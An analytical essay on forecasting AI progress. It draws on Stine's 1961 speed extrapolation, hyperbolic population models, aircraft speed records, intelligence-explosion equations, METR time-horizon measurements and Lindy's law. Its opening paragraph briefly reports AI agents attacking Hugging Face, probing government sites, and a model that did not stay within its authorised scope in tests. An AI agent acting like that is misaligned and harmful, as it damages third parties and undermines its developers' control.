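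OpenAI halted some of its work in 2026 for safety reasons. In August it announced a two-week pause in part of its training, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). It restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). In September it announced a broader pause covering its most capable models (Associated Press, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, 2026). It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). OpenAI was reportedly trying to raise tens of billions of dollars at about the same time, so a lack of money is an unlikely explanation.

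A laboratory can reverse a pause like these quickly because it still has its staff, computers and models. NASA had closed facilities and stopped building the rocket, and it took more than fifty years to send another crew around the Moon. A long pause, or one that governments enforced on every laboratory, could delay AGI by years, but Apollo can't be used to estimate how likely that is. Pauses also make AI progress harder to measure. A chart of publicly released models would leave out GPT-6.1 Astra, which existed in September 2026, and could show a plateau when the laboratories had not reached one.

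## The speed curve that pointed past the speed of light

In May 1961, the month President Kennedy asked Congress for a Moon landing, the rocket engineer G. Harry Stine published an article called "Science Fiction Is Too Conservative". He expected people to be travelling at almost infinite speed by 1982. More money might have bought a Moon base, but it could not have made Stine's forecast come true, because nothing can travel faster than light.

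### Stine's argument

Stine had reason to distrust cautious forecasts. In early 1958, a timetable in *Look* magazine put the first trip to the Moon in the 1990s. Stine himself guessed at the time that the first person would orbit the Earth in 1967, but Yuri Gagarin did it in April 1961.

An abridged reprint of Stine's article, *How to Think a Science Fiction Story*, explains his reasoning. He plotted the fastest speed people had reached at each date: 30 mph on a horse by 2000 BC, 40 mph in a ship by 1800, 128 mph in a train in 1905, and the speed of sound in an aeroplane in 1947. He saw that each kind of vehicle improved quickly and then levelled off, as aeroplanes were already starting to do, but a vehicle based on a new idea then took over, so the combined curve kept getting steeper.

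Exponential growth makes a straight line on graph paper with a logarithmic scale for speed, but Stine's curve bent upward. He then tried a reversed logarithmic scale for time as well, and the curve still bent upward. He concluded that it would become vertical by 1982, and added, "It may be sooner." He admitted he had no idea how anyone would travel that fast, but he took the curve as evidence that a major scientific breakthrough was due within twenty years.

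The method had worked at least once, if Stine's account is right. He wrote that Air Force officers used the same curve in 1953 to predict that a vehicle would reach orbital speed in late 1957, and Sputnik did so that October. However, he reported the prediction after Sputnik's launch.

Stine believed that all such trends would become vertical before 2000. He predicted that by 1981 a single person would control as much energy as the Sun produces, and that anyone born after 2000 would live forever, barring accidents. He also thought that by 1970 a computer might have as many circuits as the human brain, which he put at four billion, and asked whether such machines would think. A correct forecast of the number of circuits would not have answered that question. Sullivan (1996), in *PREDICTION*, credited him with foreseeing the exponential growth of computing power, but noted that human-level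 AI did not exist in 1970 and still did not in 1996.

### How the choice of curve sets the date

By Stine's milestones, top speed took about 9,000 years to double between the horse and the sailing ship, 63 years between the ship and the train of 1905, 18 years between that train and the first supersonic flight, and three years between that flight and Gagarin's orbit.

An exponential, with its fixed doubling time, cannot match this record. A hyperbola can, because its doubling time shrinks:

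speed = C / (T − t)^k,

where t is the date, T is the date at which speed becomes infinite, and C and k are constants. If k is 1, speed doubles whenever the remaining time halves. Eight years before T, the next doubling takes four years, the one after that takes two, and the one after that takes one.

George Stephenson's locomotive *Rocket* reached about 48 km/h in 1829, and Apollo 10 reached about 39,900 km/h in 1969. That is 9.7 doublings in 140 years, or one every 14.4 years. Light travels at 1.08 billion km/h, which is another 14.7 doublings. If speed kept doubling at that rate, it would reach the speed of light around 2180. Stine put the speed of Stephenson's locomotive at only 10 mph (16 km/h) in 1830, and starting from that figure gives an earlier date of about 2150.

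Hyperbolas through the same two points, *Rocket* and Apollo 10, give very different dates.

| Speed in km/h | 1905 | 1947 | 1961 | Infinite speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual record, with Stine's figure for 1905 | 206 | about 1,100 | about 28,000 | |
| Exponential | 1,800 | 14,000 | 27,000 | never |
| Hyperbola, k = 3 | 350 | 3,300 | 12,000 | 1986 |
| Hyperbola, k = 2 | 210 | 1,400 | 5,800 | 1974 |
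| Hyperbola, k = 1 | 100 | 310 | 810 | 1969 |

Stine was right that speed had grown faster than exponentially, since the exponential gives speeds nine times too high for 1905 and about thirteen times too high for 1947. The hyperbola with k = 2 fits both years well. But it gives only a fifth of Gagarin's speed, because rockets raised the record in a single jump, and it reaches infinite speed in 1974.

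Stine also had to choose an end date for his graph paper, because a reversed logarithmic time scale counts years back from one. A hyperbola appears as a straight line on this scale only if the end date is T. If the end date is later than T, the line bends upward, which may be all that Stine saw.

The science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein had been more careful in 1952. Broderick (2012) describes a graph in which Heinlein continued the curve of human achievement along four possible lines.

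No crew has officially flown faster than Apollo 10 did in 1969. NASA officials put the top speed of Artemis II in April 2026 at 24,664 mph, 130 mph short of the record, according to NDTV's *We Came In Fast And Hot* (2026). One of the astronauts reported a much higher reading on the onboard screens and said NASA might revise its number. Both crews reached their top speed while falling back to Earth from the Moon, and any similar trip ends at a similar speed, so the record depends partly on where governments choose to send people.

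The plateau began at about 1/27,000 of the speed of light, so relativity did not cause it. A forecaster who knew only about the light-speed limit might have expected speeds to keep rising for another two centuries. The Technium's *Plateau of Progress* describes a later chart by George Whitesides, the head of the space-tourism company Virgin Galactic, on which vehicles would reach light speed by 2060 if tenfold gains resumed. The post bets against this happening this century. It adds that most of the steady exponential trends observed so far are in information technology, and that energy-based technologies rarely improve as fast.

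### Why no vehicle can reach the speed of light

In Newton's physics, the energy of a moving object is ½mv², where m is its mass and v its speed. A 100-tonne ship at the speed of light would carry as much energy as about 1.1 million megatons of TNT, which is enormous but finite. Einstein's special theory of relativity gives a different formula:

kinetic energy = (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

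and c is the speed of light. At everyday speeds the two formulas almost agree. As v approaches c, γ grows without limit, and so does the energy.

| Speed of a 100-tonne ship | γ | Energy in megatons of TNT |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 1.15 | 330,000 |
| 90% | 2.29 | 2.8 million |
| 99% | 7.09 | 13 million |
| 99.99% | 70.7 | 150 million |
| 99.9999% | 707 | 1.5 billion |

At 99.99% of light speed, (γ − 1) is 69.7 and mc² is 9.0 × 10²¹ joules, so the ship's kinetic energy is 6.3 × 10²³ joules. At 4.18 × 10¹⁵ joules per megaton, that is about 150 million megatons, or roughly a thousand years of the world's present energy use. In *STINE*, an extract from his book *The Spike*, Broderick (1997) gives more than 220 million megatons for the same case. He doesn't show his working, but his figure would be nearly right for 99.995% of light speed, and the difference doesn't affect his argument.

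On Stine's energy trend, the ship would easily have had enough energy, because the Sun gives off that much in less than two thousandths of a second. But even the Sun's whole output would only bring the ship closer to light speed. New kinds of vehicle had kept the speed trend going before, but they can't take it past light speed, because the limit applies to every kind.

Broderick also objected that Stine had joined four or five unrelated histories into one curve. Athletes keep breaking records, he wrote, but no runner will ever cover a mile in a tenth of a second. Still, joining several technologies isn't always a mistake. The Air Force officers did it successfully in 1953, when the next technology, the ballistic missile, was already under development, but in 1961 Stine had no candidate for the vehicle after that.

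Broderick still believed in accelerating progress. In a message, Broderick (1996) reported that he had asked Stine about the old predictions and that Stine stood by them. Broderick thought parts of a plausible future might resemble them in another 50 or 100 years. That could be true of the predictions about computers or lifespans, but more time would not remove the limit set by the speed of light.

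### The brain as an existence proof

One could argue from Stine's mistake that AGI may be impossible. Vehicles got faster for centuries, and extending that trend led to faster-than-light travel, which a law of nature forbids. AI is also improving towards something nobody has built, so perhaps an undiscovered law forbids that too.

The main reply to the speed analogy is that human-level intelligence already exists, whereas nobody has observed anything travelling faster than light. A human brain weighs about 1.4 kg, uses about 20 watts and consists of ordinary matter, so the laws of physics must allow intelligence at that level. The analogy also fails Mary Hesse's test. The energy needed to accelerate a ship grows without limit as it nears the speed of light, and no known cause creates a similar barrier at the human level of intelligence.

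The reply also depends on machines being able to do what brains do. Someone who thinks intelligence requires living tissue can accept that the brain proves intelligence is possible and still doubt that a computer can have it. For forecasts about work, however, a machine only has to produce the same results, as computers already have in chess, translation and some research mathematics.

Birds showed that flight was possible, but people watched them for thousands of years before the Wrights flew in 1903. Knowing that something is possible doesn't tell us when it will be achieved or whether current methods will work. Many would-be aviators copied the flapping wing, but the Wrights succeeded with fixed wings and propellers. Similarly, language models could turn out to be the wrong approach even though the brain shows that some approach works.

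The size of the human genome suggests that the final design for AI could be compact, but it is weaker evidence that anyone is close to finding it. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters, which would fit in 750 megabytes, and only part of it concerns the brain. Some people infer that the brain's method of learning must be fairly simple, so researchers might find it soon. But a simple method can be very hard to discover, and evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find this one.

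The brain is also no evidence of how far beyond human level machines might go, just as birds were no evidence that supersonic flight was possible. But if a machine reaches human level on ordinary computers, its owners can go modestly beyond that level by copying it and perhaps running it faster. A thousand copies working at ten times human speed would do 10,000 years of work in a year. However, they might all share the same blind spots, and some problems may depend more on a better idea than on extra hours of work.

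### When a growth curve has a cause behind it

Stine had a curve but no explanation for it. A more serious hyperbolic forecast had appeared six months earlier, in a paper on world population. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, proposed that people, unlike fruit flies in a bottle, communicate and cooperate, so a larger population can get more out of its environment and grow faster. They fitted this formula to 24 estimates covering two thousand years:

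population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99.

The typical error was about 7%, and the formula reaches infinity on 13 November 2026. The date was partly a provocation, and Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) said that von Foerster did not really believe it.

The formula was very accurate for about thirty years. In the 1970s and 1980s it was closer to the truth than many demographers' projections, and the real population fell behind it only from about 1993, according to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026). For 2020 the formula gives 27 billion people, but the actual population was about 7.8 billion. The growth rate had already peaked in the early 1960s, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen points out in UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026). Anyone who compared only the total population with the curve could have missed this slowdown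 for decades.

Falling birth rates ended the feedback in which better living conditions produced faster population growth. Even before that, the data did not fix the date precisely. *End of the world in 2026?* offers another hyperbola that fits reasonably well and reaches infinity around 2100.

### The feedback that AI forecasts assume

Forecasts of accelerating AI progress usually assume that AI systems will do more of the research that produces their successors. The mathematician I. J. Good described this in 1965 as an "intelligence explosion". Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how recent models turn the idea into an equation borrowed from the economics of growth:

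growth of A per unit of time = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β).

A is the efficiency of AI software, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much extra progress comes from extra researchers, and β describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, doubling A also doubles L, because the same computers can do twice as much work. Growth is then proportional to A^(1+λ−β). It is exponential if λ equals β, slower than exponential if λ is smaller, and hyperbolic if λ is larger.

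In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) illustrate the hyperbolic case with estimates from earlier work, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. If efficiency initially grows at a rate equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months, the first doubling takes 3.9 months and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before, so efficiency would become infinite in under 17 months. Li and colleagues say that such dates are not forecasts.

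The predicted infinity matters less than the rapid growth in the months before it. In this example, efficiency rises a thousandfold in 15.5 months, whereas steady doubling every 4.5 months would take 45 months. But according to Ord, λ is at most 1 in the original growth model, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. With λ = 1 and the same β, the thousandfold gain takes about 47 months and there is no explosion. So λ, which nobody has measured well, determines whether the forecast resembles Stine's curve or an ordinary exponential.

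Ord's main objection concerns how long it takes to go round the loop once, from one AI system to a better successor. If the first round takes six months and each later round takes half as long as the last, infinitely many rounds fit into one year. If training and testing always take at least a month, however, only about a dozen rounds fit into the following year. Progress could still be extremely fast, but it would not become infinite at any date. Li and colleagues prove a similar result for their own model, in which any fixed delay in the feedback prevents the explosion.

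Growth can also be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. Ord gives the example of a quantity whose logarithm grows exponentially. It might go from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, then to 100 million in equal periods, and continue like that forever. Shrinking doubling times alone therefore don't show that growth is hyperbolic.

Few people who use these models expect infinite progress. Ord takes a predicted date for infinity as a sign that some limit missing from the model must take over before then. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption, because friction and finite resources usually turn such growth into an S-curve. Growth may still follow the hyperbola for several doublings before that happens, which could take AI well past human level, depending on where the limit lies.

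### Evidence from 2026

AI does more AI research than it used to. Li and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 days of agent running time for each human working day. That would roughly quadruple the research workforce if an agent's day were worth a full human day, or add about 31% if it were worth a tenth as much. OpenAI did not measure how much an agent's day was worth, and it acknowledged that more computing power also contributed to the change and that human steering still mattered.

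Greater use of AI doesn't show that the loop sustains itself. Anthropic's models write most of its code, but the company hasn't seen a sustained doubling in its research speed. Checking results also takes time. The day after OpenAI released its 722 mathematical manuscripts in October, it withdrew three because of a sign error. If people have to check each result before the next system can use it, each round will take at least as long as the checking.

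A feedback loop would produce the acceleration that Epoch AI found on three of four capability measures, but so could higher spending or a single good idea. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) proposes that a single idea, reasoning, sustained the trend in the time-horizon data collected by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The abilities that models gained from more data and greater size would then have already reached a plateau, with rapid gains in reasoning keeping the overall trend going for a while. If so, progress should slow once the gains from reasoning run out. The large gains in research mathematics and on ARC-AGI-3 later in 2026 show no sign of a slowdown yet, but they don't identify the cause of the earlier acceleration.

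Researchers could test for the loop more directly by holding computing power and human staff constant and measuring whether each new system shortens the time it takes to build the next. Even with perfect records, the answer would come late. Li and colleagues calculate how many improvements an observer must see before she can tell a steady rate of new ideas from an accelerating one. In their example, each improvement adds 10% and she accepts a 5% chance of error. By their approximate formula, she would need to see about 29 improvements, which would take around 11 of the 17 months before the explosion. Outsiders see only model releases and test scores, so they would probably need longer.

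## Aircraft speed records and the difficulty of dating a plateau

The official speed record for crewed aircraft that take off under their own power rose 86-fold in seventy years, to about three millionths of the speed of light. Nobody has broken it in the fifty years since.

| Year | Aircraft | Engine | Record (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1906 | Santos-Dumont 14-bis | Propeller | 41 |
| 1913 | Deperdussin Monocoque | Propeller | 204 |
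| 1934 | Macchi M.C.72 | Propeller | 709 |
| 1939 | Messerschmitt Me 209 | Propeller | 755 |
| 1945 | Gloster Meteor | Jet | 976 |
| 1956 | Fairey Delta 2 | Jet | 1,822 |
| 1961 | McDonnell Phantom II | Jet | 2,585 |
| 1965 | Lockheed YF-12A | Jet | 3,332 |
| 1976 | Lockheed SR-71 | Jet | 3,530 |

Two US Air Force officers set the last speed record in an SR-71 on 28 July 1976, though online essays sometimes date it to about 1972, the year of the last Moon landing. The record had risen only 6% since a YF-12A, a close relative of the SR-71, set it in 1965, so someone could reasonably date the plateau to either 1965 or 1976.

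The record is a good example of stacked S-curves. Propeller aircraft became five times faster between 1906 and 1913, three and a half times faster over the next 21 years, and only 6% faster between 1934 and 1939. Propellers lose efficiency as their tips approach the speed of sound, and in 1989 the fastest piston-engined aeroplane beat the 1939 record by only 13%. But the first jet flew four months after the 1939 record. Someone who predicted in spring 1939 that propeller aircraft had almost reached their limit would have been right, but applying that prediction to all aircraft would have underestimated their top speed by a factor of nearly five.

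### Why nobody built a faster aircraft

Heat was the main engineering problem. Air that a fast aircraft brings to a stop reaches a temperature of

air temperature × (1 + 0.2 M²),

where M is the aircraft's speed as a multiple of the speed of sound and temperatures are in kelvin. At high altitude the air is at about −56 °C. At Mach 2 the formula gives 117 °C, which is close to the most that Concorde's aluminium structure could stand. At the SR-71's record speed, about Mach 3.3, it gives roughly 420 °C. The SR-71 was built mostly of titanium, and its manual allowed the air entering the engines' compressors to reach 427 °C. At twice the record speed the temperature would be about 1,800 °C, and titanium melts below 1,700 °C.

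In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander says the plateau came when ramjets, engines that compress air using only the aircraft's forward motion, reached their limit at about 3,500 km/h. But the SR-71 had turbojets that worked partly like ramjets at top speed, and an uncrewed American ramjet vehicle, the X-7, had already passed Mach 4 in the 1950s. The limit was specific to the SR-71's design. Going faster would have required another expensive aircraft, and reconnaissance satellites had taken over much of the SR-71's work.

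Airlines had even less reason to pay for speed. Concorde entered service in 1976 at about 2,200 km/h, more than twice the speed of an ordinary jet, but it burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a Boeing 747. The United States had also banned civil supersonic flights over land in 1973 because of their sonic booms. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service, all with the British and French national airlines, and the last retired in 2003. Boeing planned a Mach 2.7 rival, but Congress stopped funding it in 1971, before a prototype had flown.

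Doubling an aircraft's speed also cuts the journey time by less than half, and most passengers preferred a cheap ticket to a faster flight. If a flight from London to New York takes seven hours and the traveller spends another three getting to and through airports, an aircraft twice as fast cuts the trip from 10 hours to 6.5.

AI progress could end in a similar way if most customers came to prefer a cheap model to a better one. There is little sign of that among the heaviest users. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at the prices outside customers pay, 62% more than in September. The median researcher also said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep the best coding agents for three months. But these researchers don't pay for the AI themselves, and they may value better models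 more than other customers do.

### The choice of what to count

The plateau in speed looks quite different when other vehicles are included.

| What is counted | Fastest | Change since 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Crewed aircraft taking off under their own power | 3,530 km/h (SR-71, 1976) | None |
| Crewed rocket planes dropped from another aircraft | 7,274 km/h (X-15, 1967) | None |
| Uncrewed aircraft with air-breathing engines | about 11,000 km/h (X-43A, 2004) | Large increase |
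| Airliners in service | about 2,200 km/h (Concorde, 1976–2003) | Back to about 900 km/h |
| Space probes, relative to the Sun | about 690,000 km/h (Parker Solar Probe, 2024) | 2.7 times the 1976 record |

The Space Shuttle had wings and re-entered the atmosphere at about 28,000 km/h, so a generous definition of a rocket plane would move that record to 1981. Space probes owe most of their top speed to the Sun's gravity, so their record reflects their routes more than their engines. Air travel kept growing, from about 310 million passengers in 1970 to about 4.5 billion in 2019, so the speed record would have been a poor guide to how aviation would change society.

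Speed has an agreed unit, but Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI ability has none. A rise from 20 to 21 °C is the same amount of warming as a rise from 30 to 31 °C, but no measure of AI guarantees that each extra point means the same amount of improvement. Claims that AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall" require a scale with equal steps. The time horizon, for instance, grows exponentially when counted in hours and in a straight line when counted in doublings. Forecasters can avoid part of this problem by predicting when AI will achieve a specific result, such as completing a month-long software project, instead of predicting a level of general ability.

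### Every exponential ends, but when?

In his May 2026 essay, Alexander argues that knowing a trend will end doesn't tell us when, and he gives three examples of forecasters who predicted the end too early. In countries with falling birth rates, the United Nations repeatedly projected that the fall was about to slow, but the rates kept dropping. Official forecasters predicted year after year that new solar installations would stop growing, but they kept growing. (The essay credits these projections to a "World Energy Organization", but they come from the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook*.) His third example is an analysis of AI time horizons from February 2026.

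He picked these examples because they all show the same mistake, so they can't tell us how common it is. Stine made the opposite mistake when he expected vehicle speeds to become almost infinite by 1982. But the mathematics of the S-curve supports Alexander's main point. The logistic curve is

x(t) = L / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))),

where L is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate and m is the date of the inflection point, at which the curve is halfway to the ceiling. Long before m, this is almost the same as

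x(t) ≈ (L × e^(−rm)) × e^(rt).

The ceiling L and the inflection time m appear here only in the combination L × e^(−rm). Early data can be used to estimate this product but not L and m separately, because a low ceiling with an early inflection can give the same value as a high ceiling with a late one. Raising the ceiling tenfold and delaying the inflection by 3.3 doubling times hardly changes the early curve.

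Suppose the time horizon starts at about one hour and doubles every four months. The table compares unlimited growth with possible ceilings of half a working week, five weeks and a year of work.

| Month | No ceiling | Ceiling of 20 hours | Ceiling of 200 hours | Ceiling of 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.95 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 4 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| 16 | 16 | 8.9 | 15 | 16 |
| 24 | 64 | 15 | 48 | 62 |
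| 36 | 512 | 19 | 144 | 408 |

The percentage by which an S-curve falls below the exponential it started on equals the percentage of its ceiling it has reached. It is 5% below at 5% of the ceiling and 20% below at 20%. If measurements are accurate only to within about 20%, nobody can detect the ceiling until the curve is about a fifth of the way there. At this rate of growth, the inflection point is then only eight months away.

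METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the same reason for not fitting a logistic curve to its data. With data from only the left side of the curve, small differences in the measurements can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. METR also says it has seen no sign of the growth slowing.

### A fitted inflection in June 2025

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, the third of Alexander's examples, Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons. They used the 15 models that had been the best of their time, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published the note.

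Ge and colleagues' S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. If they measured horizons in minutes, as the size of the numbers suggests, the typical error was about 5 minutes for the S-curve and 18 for the exponential. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair. They chose their curve to minimise this error, while METR fits the logarithm of the horizon. They also tested both curves on the same data used to fit them, and the S-curve has three adjustable parameters while the exponential has two.

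How error is measured matters a great deal when horizons range from seconds to hours. If a curve gives 6 minutes for a model with a 2-minute horizon, it is off by a factor of three but adds only 16 to the total squared error. If it gives 132 minutes for a model with a 120-minute horizon, it is off by only 10% but adds 144. Fitting in minutes therefore produces a curve that matches the last few models closely and is largely unaffected by the rest. Fitting logarithms gives equal weight to equal percentage errors, so the early models count as much as the recent ones.

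Ge and colleagues express their explanation for a slowdown, that reasoning sustained the trend after other gains had levelled off, as a product of two abilities:

horizon = c₁ × base × (1 + c₂ × reasoning).

Base ability covers everything except reasoning. Each of the two follows its own S-curve, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. In the fit, the curve for base ability inflects on 21 November 2024 and the curve for reasoning on 6 June 2026. The model predicts nearly the same horizons as METR's trend until about July 2026, after which its predicted horizons level off unless there is another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning.

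Ge and colleagues prove a theorem about products of S-curves that helps explain stacking. Suppose the contributions of four technologies multiply together, and each grows at the same rate until its own inflection point, then stops. The combined growth rate falls from 4 units to 3, 2, 1 and then 0. Growth from a fixed set of technologies therefore slows long before it ends. To keep the overall trend exponential, a new technology has to start growing each time an old one stops. The aircraft speed record had one such replacement, the jet, which has had no successor.

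The two-part model's errors are weak evidence for it. Its mean squared error in the horizon was 204 with S-curves for both parts, 2,875 with exponentials, and 512 with flexible curves that can take many shapes. These versions were fitted to AI models' successes and failures on individual tasks, so the error in the horizon isn't a good way to choose between them.

Later models soon exceeded the ceiling of the simple S-curve. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. GPT-5, released two months after the fitted inflection, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original tasks, so the ceiling could not have been much more than four and a half hours. METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, which raised GPT-5's horizon to 3 hours 34 minutes. Raising the ceiling in proportion puts it at about seven hours. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 eleven days after the date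 on the preprint, and Claude Mythos Preview in May. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives their horizons as about 12 hours and at least 16 hours, respectively.

Ge and colleagues wrote that they did not aim "to establish a rigorous forecast", although Alexander calls their curve a prediction. They wanted to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, but they called continued exponential growth plausible. The later horizons rule out their simple S-curve but not the two-part model, in which growth slows only from the middle of 2026. By then METR's tasks were too easy to measure the best models.

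### How good is the ruler?

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the time horizon and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR pays skilled people to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has an AI system attempt the same tasks several times and fits

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

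where t is the time the task takes people, h is the system's 50% horizon and b describes how sharply success falls on longer tasks. The 50% doesn't mean that a system has an even chance on every task of that length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

METR changed the series three times in the first half of 2026. In January it moved to Time Horizon 1.1, which added more long tasks and dropped some flawed older ones. *METR Time Horizons*, a discussion of the change, points out that the new estimate for recent models, a doubling about every three and a half months, means roughly tenfold growth a year instead of 3.3-fold. The original paper had noted a possible speed-up in 2024, but from only six models.

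On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. That is a large error for a single measurement, but when horizons double every four months it amounts to less than six weeks of progress. A chart by Dror Poleg, based on METR's results up to April, gives a doubling time of 188 days for the whole series and 129 days since 2023. METR's January figures were 196 and 131 days.

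On 8 May METR added a warning that its task suite could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Its longest tasks take people about 30 hours, and a system that completes nearly all of them fails too rarely for METR to estimate the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If METR had kept publishing figures from the same tasks, those figures could have levelled off even if the systems were improving as fast as ever.

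Longer tasks may not solve the problem. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR assumes that a task becomes harder for AI by the same amount with each doubling of the time it takes people. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape of this relationship from the data, and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their estimates also predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than the standard method did.

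Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend. When they plotted ability directly instead of converting it to human time, they got almost the same picture as METR. But they warn that another flat or steep stretch may lie beyond the longest tasks now available. Even if the systems improved at a constant rate, horizons would rise sharply on a flat stretch and seem to stall on a steep one.

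The human times are uncertain too. METR had no usable timings for 29% of the tasks, so it relied on an expert's estimate for those. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) traced the effect of this kind of uncertainty through the whole calculation. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people could change them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but it could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

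### The evidence from November 2026

On 20 November, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still growing exponentially, mainly on tasks that a computer can check. Models did worse on work that called for judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

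METR also spent from August to October inside Anthropic, reviewing its internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that by October, Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Even 1.3 times would be an acceleration, in a period when the simple S-curve would have been flattening. But METR cautioned that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the speed-up, and Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

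Time horizons are much shorter for real work inside the laboratories. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overestimate how long a research task AI can complete at OpenAI and Google, and that the gap is growing. OpenAI estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours.

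Those four percentages allow a rough calculation with METR's formula. If we treat the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October. The October figure is far below the 16 hours or more that METR measured in the spring, but the horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 to 16 minutes, which fits Naam's complaint that reliability is improving slowly. The 80% figures are less trustworthy because calculating them means extending the curve to tasks far shorter than any in the two groups.

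In late 2026, the same kind of system could show rapid growth or something close to a plateau, depending on the tasks and the success rate. Progress on tasks a computer can check, where the claim of an inflection in 2025 began, had still not clearly levelled off.

### Lindy's law

For someone who doesn't know what drives a trend, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, the rule he also used to estimate the wait for a new paradigm. It follows from a single assumption: that the observer has arrived at a random moment in the trend's life. Let T be the time the trend has lasted so far and D its total duration. The fraction already over, T/D, is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend lasts at least t more years if D is at least T + t, which is the same as saying that T/D is at most T/(T + t). So

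P(lasts at least t more years) = T / (T + t).

Alexander dates the current era of AI to 2019, which makes it seven years old. The formula gives it a 2/9, or 22%, chance of ending within two years and a 59% chance of ending within ten. He writes that the trend should continue "on average" for another seven years, but seven is the median. The average is infinite, because the formula leaves a small chance of extremely long durations.

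The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott applied this reasoning to human spaceflight in a 1993 paper in *Nature*, *Implications of the Copernican Principle for Our Future Prospects*. People had then been flying in space for 32 years. The rule gives an even chance that they would stop within another 32, and a 95% chance that they would continue for between 10 months and about 1,250 years. Gott thought this was a reason to settle other planets soon, while a space programme still existed. Crewed flights have continued past 2025, when the second 32 years ended. But the rule was only about whether people would keep flying, and for nearly all of that time nobody went further than Earth orbit. Similarly, AI research could continue for decades after the time horizon stops doubling.

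The choice of starting date strongly affects the answer. These are the chances, as of May 2026, that an AI trend ends within two years:

| Start of the trend | Age in years | Chance it ends within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 11% |
| The transformer, 2017 | 9 | 18% |
| Alexander's date, 2019 | 7 | 22% |
| Faster growth in time horizons, early 2024 | 2.4 | 45% |
| The first reasoning model, September 2024 | 1.7 | 54% |

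The last row applies if reasoning was a separate technology, as Ge and colleagues believe. Lindy's law then makes an end within two years slightly more likely than not.

The result also depends on the assumed distribution of lifetimes. Alexander mentions that his figure requires a Pareto distribution, and admits he doesn't know what that means for AI. In general, such a distribution gives

P(lasts at least t more years) = (T / (T + t))^a.

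Under the random-moment assumption, a is 1. If a is 2, because long-lived trends are rarer, the 22% rises to 40%, and if a is ½ it falls to 12%. Some processes don't follow any version of the rule. A trend with a 5% chance of ending each year has about a 10% chance of ending within two years, however old it is. Something that wears out becomes more likely to end as it ages, so a 100-year-old person can't be expected to live to 200.

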